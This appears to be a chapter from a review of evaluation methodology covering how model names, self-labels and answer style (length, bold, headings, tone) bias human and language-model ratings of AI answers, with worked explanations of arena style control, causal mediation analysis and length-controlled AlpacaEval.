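All of these experiments compare the labels "human" and "AI". Raters of AI systems more often see model names, and there appears to be no good experiment in which people rate identical answers under different model or company names. A famous name may well raise ratings, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The closest evidence comes from language models acting as raters.

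### Language models and model names

Language models, like people, trust identical content more when it is labelled "human" than when it is labelled "AI", according to research cited in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026). In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) tested labels that named a model as the author. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of the same ten titles. Each model then picked the best post for every title and scored all 30 posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this without labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels.

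The name had a large effect on which post won. Two of the judges changed how often they picked their own posts as follows:

| Judge | No label | Its own name | A rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (as "Claude") |
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% (as "Gemini") |

The scores for separate qualities moved by at most 12 percentage points. Informativeness changed most and conciseness hardly at all.

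In one false-label condition in the study by Saraf and colleagues, Gemini most often picked posts labelled "Claude", and Claude most often picked posts labelled "ChatGPT". Each judge had written the posts it most often picked, but they carried another model's name. These results don't seem to support the study's conclusion that the judges favoured posts they took to be their own.

The study used only ten titles and reports no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise. All three labels also changed at once, so a post could gain votes because a rival post now had a less favoured name. And when Claude is the judge, a name like "Claude" both brings in the model's reputation and marks the post as the judge's own.

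*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the names and tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then judged these selections instead of finished stories, so differences in wording could not affect the scores. Each judge first scored the selections without labels, and the researchers paired selections of its own with selections from other models that it had scored almost equally. The judge then scored each selection in these pairs again, once labelled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

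The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Who had really made the selection made no detectable difference (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores under "own" than under "another". Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores under "own" and lowered them under "another". GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under "another", while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised theirs under "own". These individual patterns are less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers also used the unlabelled scores to choose the pairs. Chance highs and lows in those scores could therefore distort the comparison.

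Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Greater generosity alone would not explain the lower feasibility score. Neither task has a correct answer, and labels may matter less when a judge can check a result.

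### Is this an expectation?

A rater forms an expectation before seeing the behaviour, but a language model judge usually receives the label and the answer together in one prompt. None of these experiments asked the judge beforehand how good the answer would be. A model's reputation might still work like an expectation. If a judge's training text praises one model more than another, the judge may favour answers labelled with that model's name. This explanation fits the label "your own selection" less well, because that label doesn't describe quality.

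In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, truly or falsely, that they were a particular model. They then asked them to rate the safety of a medical chatbot that supposedly ran on one model or another. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the GPT-powered chatbot at 4.77 and the Gemini-powered one at 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12 respectively. Across this task and two similar ones, the ratings favoured the option linked to the assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons.

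In a word-association task, the models even paired positive words with "Kingo", an invented model, when told they were Kingo. Kingo has no reputation that could explain this. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the models associate whatever counts as "me" with "good". They argue against role-play as an explanation because telling the models to be neutral barely reduced the effect. That evidence isn't decisive, since a model could play the assigned role and still largely ignore the request for neutrality.

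"Label effect" is therefore a better term for language models, because it leaves the cause open. "Expectation" would be easier to justify if a model's forecast of an answer's quality, made before it saw the answer, predicted how far the label changed its rating. Some of the human studies need the same caution. Reis and colleagues asked about people's attitudes to AI only after the ratings and never asked what quality they had expected.

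### When using the label is a mistake

Any difference between the ratings of two identical texts is an error if the rater is judging only the text and can see everything that matters in it. But a patient who reads advice about reflux disease can tell whether it is clear and may not know whether it is correct. In that case, it is sensible to consider who wrote it.

The formula for assimilation, $r = x + k(e - x)$, can show how much weight the source deserves. Suppose that answers from a source vary around an average quality $e$ with variance $\tau^2$, and that the rater's own impression $x$ of an answer contains random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The weight that gives the most accurate estimates on average is

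$$k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

The harder an answer is to judge, the larger $\sigma^2$ is, and the more the rater should rely on the source. For two sources with average qualities $e_H$ and $e_A$, the justified label effect is $k(e_H - e_A)$ if both have the same variances. If doctors' answers really average 6 and an AI's average 5, and $\sigma^2$ equals $\tau^2$, then $k$ is one half and a label effect of half a point is justified.

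The results of Reis and colleagues partly fit this account. The label affected ratings of reliability, which lay readers can't easily check, more than ratings of comprehensibility, which they can. But on this account a doctor's involvement should have made some difference, and answers labelled as by a doctor and an AI scored as low as those labelled as by an AI alone. People's beliefs about the sources may also be wrong or out of date. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which physicians who did not know who wrote each answer rated a language model's answers to medical questions above those of other physicians. To find out how much of a label effect is an error, researchers would have to compare it with the real difference in quality between the sources, which these experiments did not do.

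Empathy is harder to classify because the word has two meanings. A rater may be judging whether the wording is caring, which is visible in the text, or whether somebody actually cared, which depends on who wrote it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that someone unmoved by an AI's expressions of care may have good reason to be sceptical. Researchers can't separate the two judgements if they ask only how "empathetic" a reply is.

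People can also infer from the label what will happen if the advice is wrong. A doctor can lose a licence over bad advice and may be available for a follow-up question. These are good reasons to be more willing to follow a doctor's advice than the same words from an AI. But they justify rating the advice as more accurate only if accountability makes doctors more careful.

Using the label makes less sense when the aim is to compare systems. A patient with one answer needs some way to compensate for errors of judgement, but an evaluation with thousands of ratings can average those errors out. Averaging does not remove a bias that the raters share, so if a system's reputation is one point too low and every rater moves halfway towards it, the average will be half a point too low however many people take part. Raters may also judge a new version by the old one's reputation, or overlook a new fault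 because they trust the name, which would be particularly serious in a safety test. Anyone who later combines the score with the system's reputation will count the reputation twice.

Raters should be told the source of an answer, however, if the aim is to predict how people will respond to a product in use. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether patients will follow its chatbot's advice should tell test users that the advice comes from a chatbot, because patients will know this too. Keung and So add an ethical reason to tell real clients, who have a right to know what kind of counsellor they are confiding in.

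Letting a label affect a rating is most clearly an error when the rater knows that the label is uninformative. In a product-ranking experiment in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT was told that the brand names were random and carried no information. It still put the same product profile in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. But in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), language models chose a known brand over an invented one with better specifications in only 1.7% to 4.6% of cases. If ratings of AI answers follow the same pattern, names will matter most when two systems are close in quality, which is also when a small bias can change their order on a leaderboard.

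## Whether style is a bias or part of a good answer

Raters can rank answers without seeing the systems' names, but they can't avoid seeing style, because every answer has some length, layout and tone. It is also harder to decide when style should count, because headings and a kind tone, unlike a name, are part of the answer and may be why it was useful.

### Five hard cases

A feature is roughly a matter of style if, after changing it, the answer still gives the same information and serves the same purpose. Style can still make an answer better, for example by making it easier to read. It biases a rating only if it changes the rating by more than it improves the answer, or in the wrong direction.

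Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks which painkiller to buy, and the answer puts "do not take ibuprofen" in bold. The bold is style, since the words are the same without it, but it makes a person skimming on a phone more likely to notice the warning, which is the most important part of the answer. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies of learning materials, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they read. Those people were studying rather than choosing between chatbots, so the benefit may not fully carry over. Bold works by contrast, so a warning is easy to miss if every line has a bold phrase.

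Headings can be part of the content of a translation. A translation is less faithful if it adds headings to a landlord's plain letter or omits them from a contract that has them.

Whether warmth is style or part of a good answer depends on what the user wants. When a bereaved user asks which forms to send to their mother's pension provider, a sentence of condolence is style, because the forms are the same without it. When the user writes only that they keep thinking about their last phone call with her, comforting them may be all the answer needs to do. Sometimes the user explicitly asks for warmth. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected clinicians' requests to chatbots, including one for a sympathetic message to a patient with migraines. Warmth can also make agreement with a harmful plan look like support, so a rater has to check what a warm answer is agreeing with.

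"This is shingles" and "this is probably shingles" differ only in confidence, which usually counts as style. But when the diagnosis is uncertain, they are different claims, and a patient who believes the first may not go back to the doctor when the rash changes. Raters can easily reward the wrong one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference to the ratings (0.05 points per standard deviation), but this is an average over answers that needed the caution and answers that didn't.

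The last case is length. A dosing instruction gets longer if it adds "but not if you have kidney disease" or if it starts by repeating the question, and a word count doesn't distinguish between the two. In PRISM, length had a stronger link with ratings than any other measured feature. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, and this perception may well have been accurate.

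In their written comments, at least 24% of these people asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and 7% for a shorter one. The true shares are probably higher, because the keyword rules used to find these requests missed most of them. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. At least these people knew they had a preference about length, although the survey about their priorities had never asked about it.

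### How style control works

Style control counts a few features of each answer, estimates how they relate to winning votes, and adjusts the ranking for that relation, without trying to settle such cases one by one. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced it there in August 2024 with *Does style matter?* The group wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and why the Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control in the method for a rival leaderboard.

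The first step is to measure the features. LMSYS chose four: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each vote, the analyst then calculates the difference between the two answers on each feature. LMSYS divides this difference by the sum of the two values, since 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Answers of 500 and 520 words differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 words differ by 0.33. Finally, the analyst rescales the differences so that the features are comparable, and adds them to the Bradley–Terry model:

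$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'} + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f)}}.$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the rescaled difference between the two answers on feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature. Fitting the formula to the votes gives all the $\xi$ and $\gamma$ values at once. The style-controlled ranking orders the models by $\xi$. These values now predict which model would win if the two answers had equal amounts of every measured feature.

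A coefficient $\gamma$ is easiest to read as a change in odds. If $\Delta$ is in standard deviations and $\gamma$ is 0.104, a difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{0.104}$, or 1.11. Two models that would otherwise each win half the votes would then split them about 52.6% to 47.4%. A difference of two standard deviations multiplies the odds by 1.11 twice, giving odds of 1.23 and a share of about 55%.

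On a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds, the same coefficient, a $\gamma$ of 0.104, corresponds to 18 points. A model whose answers usually have one standard deviation more bold text than their opponents' would therefore lose about 18 points from the adjustment.

In Chatbot Arena, length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be long. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that length may correlate with quality, for instance when an answer to a reasoning question explains its steps, and hoped to run randomised trials.

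In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's messages. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. Emoji count made almost no difference (−0.004), and length was still by far the strongest feature (0.238). With the new controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

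Very positive answers won 64% of their votes against neutral ones. This figure is not adjusted for model or answer length, so it can't be read as the effect of cheerfulness. More surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* suggests that these votes probably include prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insulting answer. If so, tone is part of a good answer to those prompts, and a correction that always treats it as style would penalise answers for doing what the user asked.

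### What 137,293 French votes show

The most detailed test of style control so far comes from Compar:IA, the French arena. Zilinskas and colleagues (September 2026) analysed 137,293 votes that picked a winner, and measured only the text on the screen when the user voted. Their main analysis of formatting covers 137,113 of these votes and 116 models. A second, "joint" analysis adds length and several measures of language, and covers the 127,092 votes that had every measurement.

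One of the language measures is vocabulary variety, the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. Unlike a simple count of different words, it is almost unrelated to the length of the answer. The percentages below show how the odds of winning change with a difference of one standard deviation:

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
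| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimates for formatting mostly shrink from left to right because the features occur together. An answer with many headings usually also has bold text and many words, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes the effects of the others. Bold and vocabulary variety held up best. Their 95% intervals in the joint analysis are 8.8% to 13.6% and 14.9% to 18.9%, but the data don't identify users, so the intervals don't account for people who voted many times.

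Variety of vocabulary, the strongest feature in the table, is also one of the hardest to classify as style or content. A writer can vary words for stylistic effect, but an answer that makes six different points will also use a wider range of words than one that makes the same point six times. Zilinskas and colleagues checked that names were not the whole explanation, but the measure may still reflect how specific an answer is to its topic.

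The value of a feature also varied with the task. Bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning when users asked for advice and 28.1% higher odds when they asked for code. The estimate for bold was negative only for translation (−11.8%), and its interval includes zero. Code blocks, the boxes in which chatbots display programs, were associated with higher odds for code and translation but lower odds for ordinary writing (−6.1%). In a translation, the box may help by separating the text the user wants to copy from the chatbot's remarks. These task results are exploratory, because the researchers sorted prompts by keywords and didn't check how well this worked.

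Extra length went with 44.6% higher odds when the answers were short, but only 6.3% when they were already long. This pattern would be expected if length stands for completeness, since the first additions to a very short answer are likely to contain something the user needs. It would also be expected if raters simply disliked very short answers.

The joint adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model, fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The live leaderboard uses different data and has style control on by default. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 1st there with style control and 47th without it, while Mistral Medium ranked 28th with it and 2nd without it.

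These moves are large, but accuracy rose only slightly. The model with formatting alone predicted the winner in 63.5% of votes, and the full model did so in 64.2%. Many of the 116 models being rated probably have similar ratings, so a change of a few dozen points can move one past many others.

### Why the benchmarks did not settle it

If style control removes a distraction, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. Their main comparison was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The others cover science questions, mathematics, puzzles, programming and mixed tasks. The table shows how closely each ranking matched the order of the models on the benchmark:

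| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting removed | Length and language removed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

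Removing formatting lowered the agreement on all seven, but none of the differences is statistically decisive. For the Epoch index, the change was −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.079 to +0.054. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but the data can't distinguish a small improvement from a small loss. The seven falls are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because many of the same models appear in several rows.

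The full adjustment did worse than the raw ranking on six of the seven. On the Epoch index, it lowered the correlation by 0.081, but the interval for the change ran from −0.199 to +0.005, so the evidence against the adjustment is inconclusive. The formatting adjustment slightly raised agreement with the rankings of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) in all four comparisons, though these increases could also be due to chance. The largest ranking changes are untested because GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were not matched to the Epoch index.

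Even a precise result would not have shown whether voters are right to favour formatting. Suppose that voters like bold for no good reason, and that the companies with the most capable models train them to use a lot of it. The bold then pushes capable models up the raw ranking. Removing its effect from the ranking would lower the agreement with benchmarks, even though the bold never helped users. If bold did help readers but mainly weak models used it, removing its effect would raise the agreement. Benchmarks of this kind usually check whether an answer is correct, so they don't measure how much good layout helps readers.

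Formatting may go along with other qualities that voters like. Models that formatted more had higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), and they still tended to have higher ratings after style control (0.46). But both correlations come from the same votes, so we can't tell from them whether those other qualities are accuracy, completeness or other aspects of style.

### The argument for adjusted rankings

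The case for ranking models by their style-controlled ratings has three premises:

1. Style moves votes.
2. That influence is not quality.
3. The regression removes that influence and nothing else.

If all three are true, the adjusted ranking is a better measure of quality than the raw one.

All the arena evidence for the first premise is correlational, and much of the correlation reflects differences between models. In the Compar:IA data, bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning before the researchers adjusted for which model wrote each answer, and 11.0% higher odds afterwards. Unmeasured differences in content may explain some of the remaining association. For example, a model may use more bold on prompts where it has more to say.

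The clinicians' votes in MedArena, only 1,571 in total, show how hard it is to separate the effects of individual style features. The answers they preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for the models and for formatting, length was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that length does not meaningfully affect judgements of quality, but their interval still allows an increase of up to 38% in the odds of an answer being preferred for each standard deviation of length. Bold had a large positive coefficient and lists a clearly negative one, which may reflect how often the two occur together more than any dislike of lists.

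Comparisons within one model are more persuasive. Later in the PRISM conversations, people rated two answers to the same message from the same model, and one standard deviation of extra length was still associated with 1.84 more points. But the longer answer may have been better, so the best support for the first premise comes from rewriting answers to change only their style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five language models chose between formatted text and plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models picked the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people picked it 57% of the time on average. The 60 human choices are too few to rule out an even split. The first premise is therefore well supported for most of these language models, and plausible but less secure for people.

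The second premise is harder to defend when style makes an answer more useful. If bold helps a patient find a warning, the votes it wins are votes for quality. In MedArena, clinicians gave written reasons for 153 votes. About a third of these mentioned depth and detail, and only about a fifth mentioned accuracy. For requests about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity. That percentage must rest on few comments, but it would be odd to call those clinicians biased when the task was to explain something clearly.

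A defender of the premise can reply that a signal of quality may stop being useful when developers compete for votes. Training a model to add headings is much easier than training it to be right. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from LMArena that Meta had not made it clear enough that its entry was a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference. The same experimental version fell when the arena controlled for style and sentiment. This shows that developers have the means and the motive to train for votes, though it doesn't prove that the model's appeal was superficial.

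The reply justifies suspicion of style. It is strongest when the ranking is meant to measure something layout can't improve, such as mathematical ability, and weak when people will use the ranking to choose a tool for writing patient leaflets. Whether the second premise is true therefore depends on the ranking's purpose, and a general leaderboard serves many purposes.

The third premise is the least plausible. When a regression removes the effect of the features it counts, it also removes the effect of any content correlated with them. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, studied people's choices between two descriptions of the emotions in a video. A simple formula that used only the length of each description and which model wrote it scored 65.8 at predicting the choices, while a trained model that received the video, sound and text scored 66.8. Yang and colleagues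 then trained a text-only judge whose "content" score for a description could not correlate with its length or with how often the model that wrote it won. This judge scored 50.5, about as good as guessing, while the same design without the restriction scored 61.3.

These judges may have learned little except style. But a model that describes emotions accurately will also win often, so a score that must be uncorrelated with winning can't reflect that accuracy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may have removed legitimate signals of quality. Style control in an arena is less drastic, since each model keeps its own rating, but it has the same weakness when longer answers are more complete.

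Adjusting for style also requires deciding which features count as style. Wu and colleagues counted the presence of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that citations are a mixture of style and content. In 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, researchers favoured answers that drew on a wider range of sources (1.8 percentage points per standard deviation) but disfavoured those with more citations overall (−3.5 points). In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, answers lost 10.1 points per standard deviation of mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list. Frequent citations may just make an answer tiring to read, but a citation with no matching reference is a fault in content because the reader can't check the claim. Adjusting for mismatches would keep the ratings from reflecting that fault. The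 four language models that judged the same answers showed no comparable penalty for mismatches.

The regression can also remove too little. The Compar:IA analysis has no measure of confidence or flattery, so a model that wins votes by sounding certain keeps all of them in its rating. The formula also gives every bold phrase the same weight, whether it marks a warning or a cliché. The regression deducts only the average value of bold, which limits the harm. A model that uses bold unusually well still gets credit for the votes it wins beyond that average, while a model that uses it pointlessly loses more than it gained.

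The best reply to these problems is to drop the words "and nothing else". Zilinskas and colleagues propose that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, choose the features in advance and state what the adjustment removes. The gap between a model's two ranks then shows how much its position depends on the measured features, without any claim about which rank is correct. In MedArena the gap was small, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of ratings, so a hospital could mostly ignore the issue. Only the top of the adjusted ranking is unclear, because the paper's text and its supplementary table list different leaders. On Compar:IA, GPT-5.3 is 47th on one list and 1st on the other, so a buyer would be unwise to rely on either.

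Publishing both lists also has drawbacks. Companies can advertise whichever rank is higher, and the choice of default still matters because many readers will only look at the list that the site shows first. A developer who trains for the raw ranking has a reason to add bold text everywhere, while one who trains for the adjusted ranking has little reason to add it even to a warning about ibuprofen.

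## Splitting a rating difference into direct and indirect effects

Style control compares many models at once. A company that has replaced one version of its assistant with another only needs to know how much of the rise in ratings came through style. *Mediation analysis* is meant to estimate this by splitting the total effect of the switch into a part that passes through a chosen mediator, here style, and a part that does not.

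In the invented example, the average rating was 5.0 with the old version and 5.6 with the new one. Suppose the company also sorts the conversations by tone:

| Version | Plain | Warm | Share of conversations that were warm | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4.8 | 5.3 | 40% | 5.0 |
| New | 4.9 | 5.7 | 87.5% | 5.6 |

Users of both versions gave warm conversations higher ratings, and the new version was warm more than twice as often, so tone probably explains part of the rise. To calculate how much, we assume for now that the company would see the same four averages if it set the tone of every conversation itself. This assumption is often false for real data, but it makes the definitions easier to follow.

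### Total, controlled and natural effects

Let $Y(a, m)$ be the rating a user would give after a conversation with version $a$ in tone $m$. Let $M(a)$ be the tone that version $a$ would use with that user if nobody interfered. Let $E$ be the average over all users.

The *total effect* is

$$TE = E[Y(\text{new}, M(\text{new}))] - E[Y(\text{old}, M(\text{old}))].$$

Each version keeps its usual tone, so this is the difference the company measured: 5.6 − 5.0 = 0.6.

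The *controlled direct effect* is

$$CDE(m) = E[Y(\text{new}, m)] - E[Y(\text{old}, m)].$$

The controlled direct effect is how much higher the new version would be rated than the old one if every conversation had the same tone. It would be 4.9 − 4.8 = 0.1 if every conversation were plain and 5.7 − 5.3 = 0.4 if every conversation were warm. Which value is relevant depends on what the company plans to do. If it is about to instruct all its assistants to write plainly, it should expect the new version to be rated only 0.1 higher.

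The *natural direct effect* is

$$NDE = E[Y(\text{new}, M(\text{old}))] - E[Y(\text{old}, M(\text{old}))].$$

Each user gets the new version, but in the tone the old version would have used with them. With 40% of conversations warm, the new version would average 0.6 × 4.9 + 0.4 × 5.7 = 5.22, which is 0.22 above the old version. Averaging the two controlled effects, weighted by how often the old version used each tone, gives the same figure, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22.

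The *natural indirect effect* is

$$NIE = E[Y(\text{new}, M(\text{new}))] - E[Y(\text{new}, M(\text{old}))].$$

Users still have the new version, and only the tone changes, from the one the old version would have used to the one the new version uses. The average rating rises from 5.22 to 5.6, so the indirect effect is 0.38. The two natural effects add up to 0.6 because the 5.22 cancels out.

These definitions come largely from epidemiology. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace the controlled direct effect to a 1986 paper by Robins. They illustrate the natural effects with a trial in which smokers quit and have fewer heart attacks. A doctor might ask how much of that benefit doesn't come from lower blood pressure. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, formally defined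 the answer as the "pure" direct effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, calls it the "natural" direct effect.

The natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. Without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, so the natural direct effect of the drug is zero. If a doctor makes sure the patient takes aspirin either way, the drug works, and the controlled direct effect is not zero. The natural direct effect is the relevant one for a company that wants the new version's other improvements while keeping its users' existing mix of warm and plain conversations.

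"Direct" means only "not through tone". The 0.22 points therefore include the effects of better advice, tidier layout and anything else that came with the new version, even the name at the top of the screen.

### Why tone's share is 63% or 40%

The share of the rise attributed to tone depends on whether the calculation switches the version or the tone first. Switching the version first gives an indirect effect of 0.38, or 63% of the 0.6 rise. If the tone is switched first, the old version would be warm in 87.5% of conversations and would average 0.125 × 4.8 + 0.875 × 5.3 = 5.2375. The indirect effect is then 0.2375, or 40% of the rise, and switching the version adds the remaining 0.3625.

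The two answers differ because version and tone interact. Warmth adds 0.5 points to the old version's rating and 0.8 to the new one's, perhaps because people appreciate warmth more when the advice works. The new version makes an extra 47.5% of conversations warm, so the additional 0.3 points raise the average rating by 0.3 × 0.475 = 0.1425. This increase depends on both the new version and its warmer tone, so it is counted as part of the effect of whichever is switched last.

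*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* gives the variants separate names. The direct effect is "pure" if it uses the old version's tones (0.22) and "total" if it uses the new version's (0.3625). The indirect effect is "pure" if it holds the system at the old version (0.2375) and "total" if it holds it at the new one (0.38). The pure version of either effect and the total version of the other always add up to 0.6. Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects are both pure, so here they add up to only 0.4575.

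VanderWeele (2014), in *A unification of mediation and interaction*, avoids having to choose an order by reporting four parts. With plain tone as the starting point, they are:

| VanderWeele's part | What it stands for here | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | The new version, always plain | 4.9 − 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Reference interaction | More benefit from the warmth that the old version already had | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.12 |
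| Mediated interaction | More benefit from the added warmth | 0.3 × 0.475 | 0.1425 |
| Pure indirect effect | The added warmth, at its value in the old version | 0.5 × 0.475 | 0.2375 |

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that mediated interaction, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, can be useful information. In this example it accounts for nearly a quarter of the rise, and the company would lose that part if it reversed either the version change or the tone change.

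Interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the protein has any effect alone, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works.

Analysts commonly estimate the effect of the new version with and without adjusting for tone, and take the difference as the effect of tone. In this example, with groups of equal size, an ordinary regression without an interaction term would give a direct effect of about 0.32, leaving 0.28 for tone. This share, 47%, is a third answer. Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, criticise this practice and warn that it often relies on unrealistic assumptions. A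 percentage "due to tone" is hard to interpret unless the analyst says which effects it compares.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues applied the idea of a controlled direct effect to correct AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard, for answer length. Each model on the leaderboard answers the same 805 instructions. At the time, GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gave the probability that it preferred the evaluated model's answer. A model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model level with the baseline scores 50%. The judge favoured long answers, so Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

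They began by fitting a regression to the judge's preferences. It puts the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ at

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The $\theta$ terms are the general strengths of the two models. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much length affects the result. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. The tanh function flattens out, so that one standard deviation of extra length counts as 0.76, two count as 0.96 and three as 0.995. Padding an answer that is already very long therefore adds almost nothing.

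The correction sets $\Delta$ to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the resulting predictions over all the instructions. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline but its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.8. Its raw win rate would be about 65%, and its length-controlled win rate would be 50%.

The method gives each answer the length of the baseline's answer to the same instruction, which seems closer to a natural direct effect than a controlled one. The two effects are equal in this formula because it depends only on the difference in length, not on whether both answers are short or long. Style control in arenas makes a similar adjustment for several features at once.

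To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. The correction changed these to 41.9% and 51.6%. The remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer may leave out something useful. On the leaderboard, the correction helped models with short answers most. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell eight.

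The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters tend to choose longer answers too, so the closer agreement doesn't show that the adjusted score measures quality alone. It may mean that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more strongly than people did.

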